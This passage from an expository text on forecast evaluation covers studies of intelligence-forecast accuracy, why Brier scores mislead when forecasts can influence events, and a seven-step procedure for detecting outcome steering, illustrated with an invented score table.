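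### The measured accuracy of intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies rarely publish their scores. One of the few large studies is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), in which the psychologist David Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former Canadian intelligence manager, checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. The analysts were also well calibrated. Their errors were mostly underconfidence, which was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Hedging doesn't explain these results, since the analysts seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%.

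Later studies are less favourable. In 2018 Bradford Stastny and Paul Lehner compared US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market on the same questions and found the market more accurate. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so the researchers had to rely on readers' judgements of what numbers the words implied. Mandel replied in 2019 that it was too soon to tell which was better. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested nearly 2,000 national security officials and found them strongly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time. They were answering survey questions, whereas a finished report usually passes through colleagues and editors, which may explain part of the contrast with Canada.

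Such records leave out whether anyone acted on a forecast, so a warning that helped prevent the predicted event counts as an error. They also leave out statements too vague to judge true or false, and dangers that nobody forecast.

A forecaster can also have a good average score despite missing the one event that matters. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 100. A calm analyst gives a 2% chance every month and has a Brier score of 0.010. An alert analyst gives 30% in the month of the attack and in nine quiet months, and 2% in the rest. The alert analyst's score is worse, at about 0.013, but the warnings are more useful. Under the costs used earlier, mobilising in the ten months with 30% forecasts would cost 50 and cut the loss from the attack from 100 to 40. The total would be 90 instead of 100, even if mobilising deterred nobody.

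### A procedure for contested questions

An evaluator can avoid many of these errors by keeping several records and reading them together.

1. Sort the questions before anyone forecasts. Decide whether people who see the forecast could change the outcome, and keep separate records for reacting and non-reacting targets.
2. Seal the forecasts. Each forecaster lodges every forecast with a records officer before anyone else sees it. Where it is safe, keep a random share sealed until the questions settle, as in the withholding test. The Brier score works normally on these, because a forecast that nobody has seen can't change the event. Ask separately for the conditional forecasts that readers need.
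3. Score only the action taken, and mark forecasts for the other actions as untested. Let people with no stake in the result decide which action occurred and how the question turned out.
4. Compare each score with a simple baseline. In the 100-month example, always saying 1% would score 0.0099 and beat both analysts. For a conditional forecast, use how often the event followed the same action in similar circumstances.
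5. Give the same question to several forecasters at the same time and compare their scores. They should work separately and, if they are AI systems, rest on different models.
6. Keep a separate file of warnings that led to action, and don't count a quiet outcome as a miss. Check facts that predate the decision, such as whether the enemy had already ordered an attack. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists outcomes of this kind among the known remedies, since the reader's decision can't change them.
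7. Look for steering. Ask forecasters to explain any difference between their sealed and published numbers, and forbid them to bet on the outcome.

Evaluators can also use the file in step 6 to give partial credit. In the earlier mobilisation example, the opponent's prompt withdrawal raised the chance that the warning had worked from 22% to 63%, so the analyst could receive 0.63 of the credit for a prevented attack. Someone other than the analyst should estimate the probabilities behind that figure, because the analyst could otherwise earn more credit by exaggerating the original danger.

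For step 7, Chan suggests paying forecasters a flat fee and penalising false reports that an audit uncovers. A flat fee removes the gain from steering outcomes, whereas adding penalties to an ordinary proper score only reduces it. But an auditor can rarely prove that a plausible number was false, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to penalise an AI system this way.

The invented scores below show why the records should stay separate. Eva and Farid each answered the same 300 questions.

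| Record | Forecasts | Eva | Farid | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reacting targets | 120 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Reacting targets, sealed | 60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Reacting targets, published | 120 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| All forecasts | 300 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Farid has the better overall score, but he did slightly worse than the baseline whenever his forecast couldn't influence the event. He may be steering outcomes on purpose, or his readers may trust him enough to make his forecasts come true. An evaluator could check his drafts for a motive, but neither explanation is a reason to rely on his next forecast of an event he can't affect.

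Eva's lead of 0.04 over the baseline on the 60 sealed forecasts is uncertain. If the difference between her score and the baseline's typically varies by about 0.2 from one question to the next, the standard error of that lead is about 0.026, and the lead is only about one and a half times as large. Her lead on the 120 non-reacting targets is nearly three times its standard error, so it is much better evidence of skill.
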